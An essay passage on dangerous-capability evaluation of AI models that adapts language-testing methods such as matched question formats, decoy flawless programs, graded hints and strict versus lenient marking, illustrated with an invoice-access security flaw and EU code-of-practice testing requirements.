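The European Union's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI gives companies a way to comply with the EU's AI Act. Besides its rule about matching likely misusers, the code's *Safety & Security Chapter* requires companies to test models with the tools that ordinary users will have. Testing teams should have access, where appropriate, to the model's activations, its output probabilities and the version with the fewest safeguards. They also need enough computation for long and repeated runs, and enough staff to find bugs and refusals that lower the scores. Under the code, 20 working days is suitable for most evaluations. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), the European Commission could start enforcing the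 underlying rules in August 2026.

The Future of Life Institute also compared what eight developers had reported about their 2025 models. It recorded practices such as flexible token limits in cybersecurity tests and results over five attempts in tests related to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Allowing five attempts makes sense if the worry is that someone might succeed once, but it would be misleading in an advertisement for a medical assistant.

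Testers can't always match the skills of misusers. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) argues that testers can probably outdo amateurs but perhaps not a hostile state, whose abilities are secret. An evaluation result can also go out of date even if the model doesn't change. Goemans (2026) describes gains from using more computation during the task or building a better system around the model, and argues that these gains weaken rules based on the model alone.

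All this guidance is mainly about getting the best performance out of a model. The code's appendix on elicitation doesn't require testers to ask the same question in more than one format, though the access it gives them would make that easy.

### One program, with and without options

Suppose a tester has 100 short programs, each with one security flaw. One program lets customers of an online shop download their invoices by logging in and entering an invoice number. It checks that the customer has logged in, but not that the invoice is hers, so anyone with an account can read other people's invoices by trying different numbers.

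The simplest method to borrow from language testing is a matched pair of questions. In the productive version, the tester asks "What is the security flaw in this program?" and the model writes an answer. In the receptive version, the tester asks the same question about the same program but gives the model four answers to choose from. Any difference in the scores must then come from the options, chance or the marking. If the productive version asked for a general review instead, the two versions would differ in the question as well as the options.

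Matched versions are easier to use with models than with people. Webb had to split the words between the two tests, because students remember what they have just seen. With a model, nothing carries over from one session to a new one, so evaluators can give it both versions of every question. Several studies have removed the answer options from existing multiple-choice tests. SimpleBench, a set of more than 200 trick questions and everyday puzzles, has separate rankings for multiple-choice and open-ended answers.

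One objection is that the options contain the answer. If the tester publishes the multiple-choice version and later models train on it, the free-response version no longer tests whether they can find the flaw. Kelly and colleagues released only about a fifth of their questions, partly for this reason. But when questions are private, outsiders can't check whether the wrong options are too easy to rule out.

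### Programs with nothing wrong

Language testers mix invented words into a vocabulary list to catch people who tick every word. The equivalent here is a program without the flaw. The tester repairs a copy of each program by adding a check that the invoice belongs to the customer, then asks about the originals and the repaired copies in separate sessions. The question has to change to "Does this program let customers see data that isn't theirs?", because the earlier wording implies there is a flaw.

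Suppose one model flags 90 of the 100 original programs and 60 of the repaired ones, while another flags 80 and 10. The first has the higher raw score, but after the correction used for vocabulary tests, it scores 75 per cent and the second scores 78. The second is also far more useful to a programmer because it gives her fewer false alarms to investigate.

The tester could also invent a type of attack, such as a "mirrored ledger attack", and ask whether the invoice program is vulnerable to it. If a model explains how the attack works, it would probably explain any attack it was asked about, real or invented. Kelly and colleagues similarly collected questions with false premises, one of the areas in which models make elementary mistakes.

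The main difficulty is confirming that the repaired programs are sound. A tester can be certain that "flandle" is not an English word, but may overlook a remaining flaw in a repaired program. A model that finds the flaw would lose marks for its greater knowledge, like the learner who ticks "obsolation". An expert therefore has to review at least some of the responses scored as false alarms, and will need more expertise as the models improve.

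### Adding hints one at a time

Laufer and Goldstein's four questions about a word such as *Löffel* require different amounts of knowledge. A tester can arrange questions about a program in the same way, starting with the least help and adding more only if the model fails. Two imaginary models might find these numbers of flaws in the 100 programs:

| What the tester asks, using the invoice program as the example | Model A | Model B |
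|---|---|---|
| "Please review this program." | 20 | 20 |
| "What is the security flaw in this program?" | 75 | 25 |
| The same question, plus "Think about who can download an invoice." | 80 | 45 |
| The same question, with four descriptions to choose from | 90 | 90 |

The two models look alike in the first and last rows but differ in the rows between. Model A usually finds the flaw as soon as someone mentions security, so it had the ability, but the vague request didn't elicit it. An attacker or an employer could elicit it with one sentence. Model B needs to see the answer before it can identify it.

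The tester can also show the four descriptions without the program, as Chandak and colleagues did with benchmark options, to see whether their wording gives the answer away. The hints and this check can help the tester distinguish three explanations that are all consistent with a failed review and a correct choice.

Cost is an obvious objection. Ten attempts at each of four steps make 40 answers per program instead of one, and somebody has to write the hints. *Explain Your Code* (2026) suggests that the cost is manageable for short questions, although it didn't test hints. In that study, an AI system examined 247 students about their own programs in 546 sittings, at an average cost of at most $1.37 a sitting. Staff spent two or three hours per exercise reviewing the topics, however many students took it. An agent task that uses 30 million tokens per attempt would cost far more, so for such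 tasks testers could save hints for cases where a missed ability would be dangerous.

A more serious problem is that hints vary in how much they give away. "Think about who can download an invoice" comes close to stating the flaw, while a hint for another program might only point to the right page. The steps are then in a sensible order for each program but aren't equally far apart, so a rise from 25 to 45 doesn't represent a fixed gain in ability. The tester can reduce the problem by having several people write hints following the same rules and checking whether the results depend on who wrote the hints.

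### Strict and lenient marks

Suppose a model answers, "Access to the invoices should be tighter." A lenient marker might accept this because it concerns the right part of the program. A strict marker would require the model to state that the program never checks whose invoice it is. The tester can report both marks, as Webb did for misspelt words. If Model B found 25 flaws under strict marking and 50 under lenient marking, about half of what it appeared to know would be too vague for a programmer to act on.

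Software allows a version of this that doesn't require judging wording. The tester asks the model to repair a program, runs an automatic test on the repair, and then asks the people who maintain the program whether they would accept it. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) links to a study that found maintainers would not accept many of the solutions that pass SWE-bench, a standard automated test of software repairs.

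Human markers are a weak point of this method. *Scalable Conversational Assessment* (2026) describes a study in which 28 people marked programming work using the same written criteria. Their agreement was close to zero, and they were inconsistent even when re-marking the same work. In one set of British medical examinations, differences in examiners' strictness changed about one result in 25 from a pass to a fail or the reverse. A one-sentence answer with a reference answer beside it should be easier to mark than a student's whole program. Testers who use a language model for marking still need to check its marks, and AISI's *Science of Evaluations* series includes a statistical method for doing so.

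The tester also has to fix both standards before seeing the results, or she can choose standards that give the answer she wants. Hong and colleagues lowered the threshold for success on one of their tasks after the trial had ended, because experimental constraints had made the original one too demanding. They didn't yet know which results came from the AI group, so they couldn't have deliberately favoured either side.

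### Rating what each question demands

Another approach is to rate the demands of each question instead of writing new versions of it. *Using Profiles of Cognitive Capability to Assess AI Suitability for Workplace Tasks* (Prunty, Tešić and colleagues, 2026) compares this approach to the high jump. Knowing that an athlete can clear two metres helps to predict how she will do at a new height, but knowing that she cleared 85 per cent of her jumps helps only if we also know how high the bar was.

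Prunty and colleagues list 18 capabilities, such as working memory and understanding other people's minds. A language model rates how much of each capability each question in existing benchmarks requires, from 0 (none) to 5 (very high). An AI system's profile shows the level at which it starts to fail on each capability. They profiled six systems and found that scores varied more between capabilities than between model families.

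The invoice program might get the same rating for knowledge of security whether or not the model sees four descriptions. A general review would probably get a higher rating for planning and attention, because the model has to decide what to check. If a model does poorly on many unrelated tasks that are rated high for planning, that would help explain why it missed the flaw in a review but found it when asked.

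These profiles are the most developed of the methods described here, but they have limits. Prunty and colleagues checked their method on simulated systems whose abilities they had set themselves. This shows that the calculation works, but not that real systems have 18 separate abilities. For workplace tasks, they asked 410 employees how important each capability was, not how much of it the work required. The results can therefore suggest where to try an AI system, but not whether it will meet the job's demands. They recommend a pilot before anyone relies on the system.

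The six levels are based partly on an intuitive sense of how many people could meet each demand. Better data on human performance would help, but existing data are often incomplete. *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales* (2026), which uses human results to set such scales, describes one set of 401 questions answered by 189 people in the United States and Britain. The data include no information on individuals, so researchers can't work out how a particular group did.

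### Reporting the gap with the score

The easiest change would be to print the gap next to the score. A report might state that Model B found the flaw in 25 per cent of programs unaided and in 90 per cent when given four options. Correcting for guessing lowers the second figure to 87 per cent, so the gap is 62 points. For Model A, the gap on the same questions would be 12 points. As with learners' vocabulary, the report would also need to give the two questions and the marking rule.

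Kelly and colleagues already report a different gap, between being right at least once and being right every time, which ranged from 7.6 to 80.1 percentage points across their 18 models. AISI's curves similarly show how far a score at a small computing budget falls below one at a large budget. Both gaps concern answers the model produced itself, so they are more direct evidence of what it can do than a gap between choosing an answer and writing one.

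Nobody has established that a large gap between choosing and writing predicts anything. Model B's 62-point gap might mean that a little training would let it find flaws unaided, or only that recognising a flaw from a description is much easier than finding one. A safety team that treated every large gap as a warning might spend months on models that have no hidden ability.

Testers could check whether the gap between the flaws a model recognises and those it finds unaided predicts how much it can improve. METR already recommends having a second team try to improve on the first team's results, and checking earlier estimates against what models later turn out to do. Testers could take 20 models that find about a quarter of the flaws unaided but differ in how many they recognise, then spend the same effort on prompts, tools and fine-tuning for each. If the models with the largest gaps improved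 most, the gap might be a useful warning. The testers would also have to compare the models' general ability, because a stronger model may both recognise more flaws and learn faster. And they would need to include programs with unfamiliar kinds of flaw, since fine-tuning might have taught the models to find the familiar ones.
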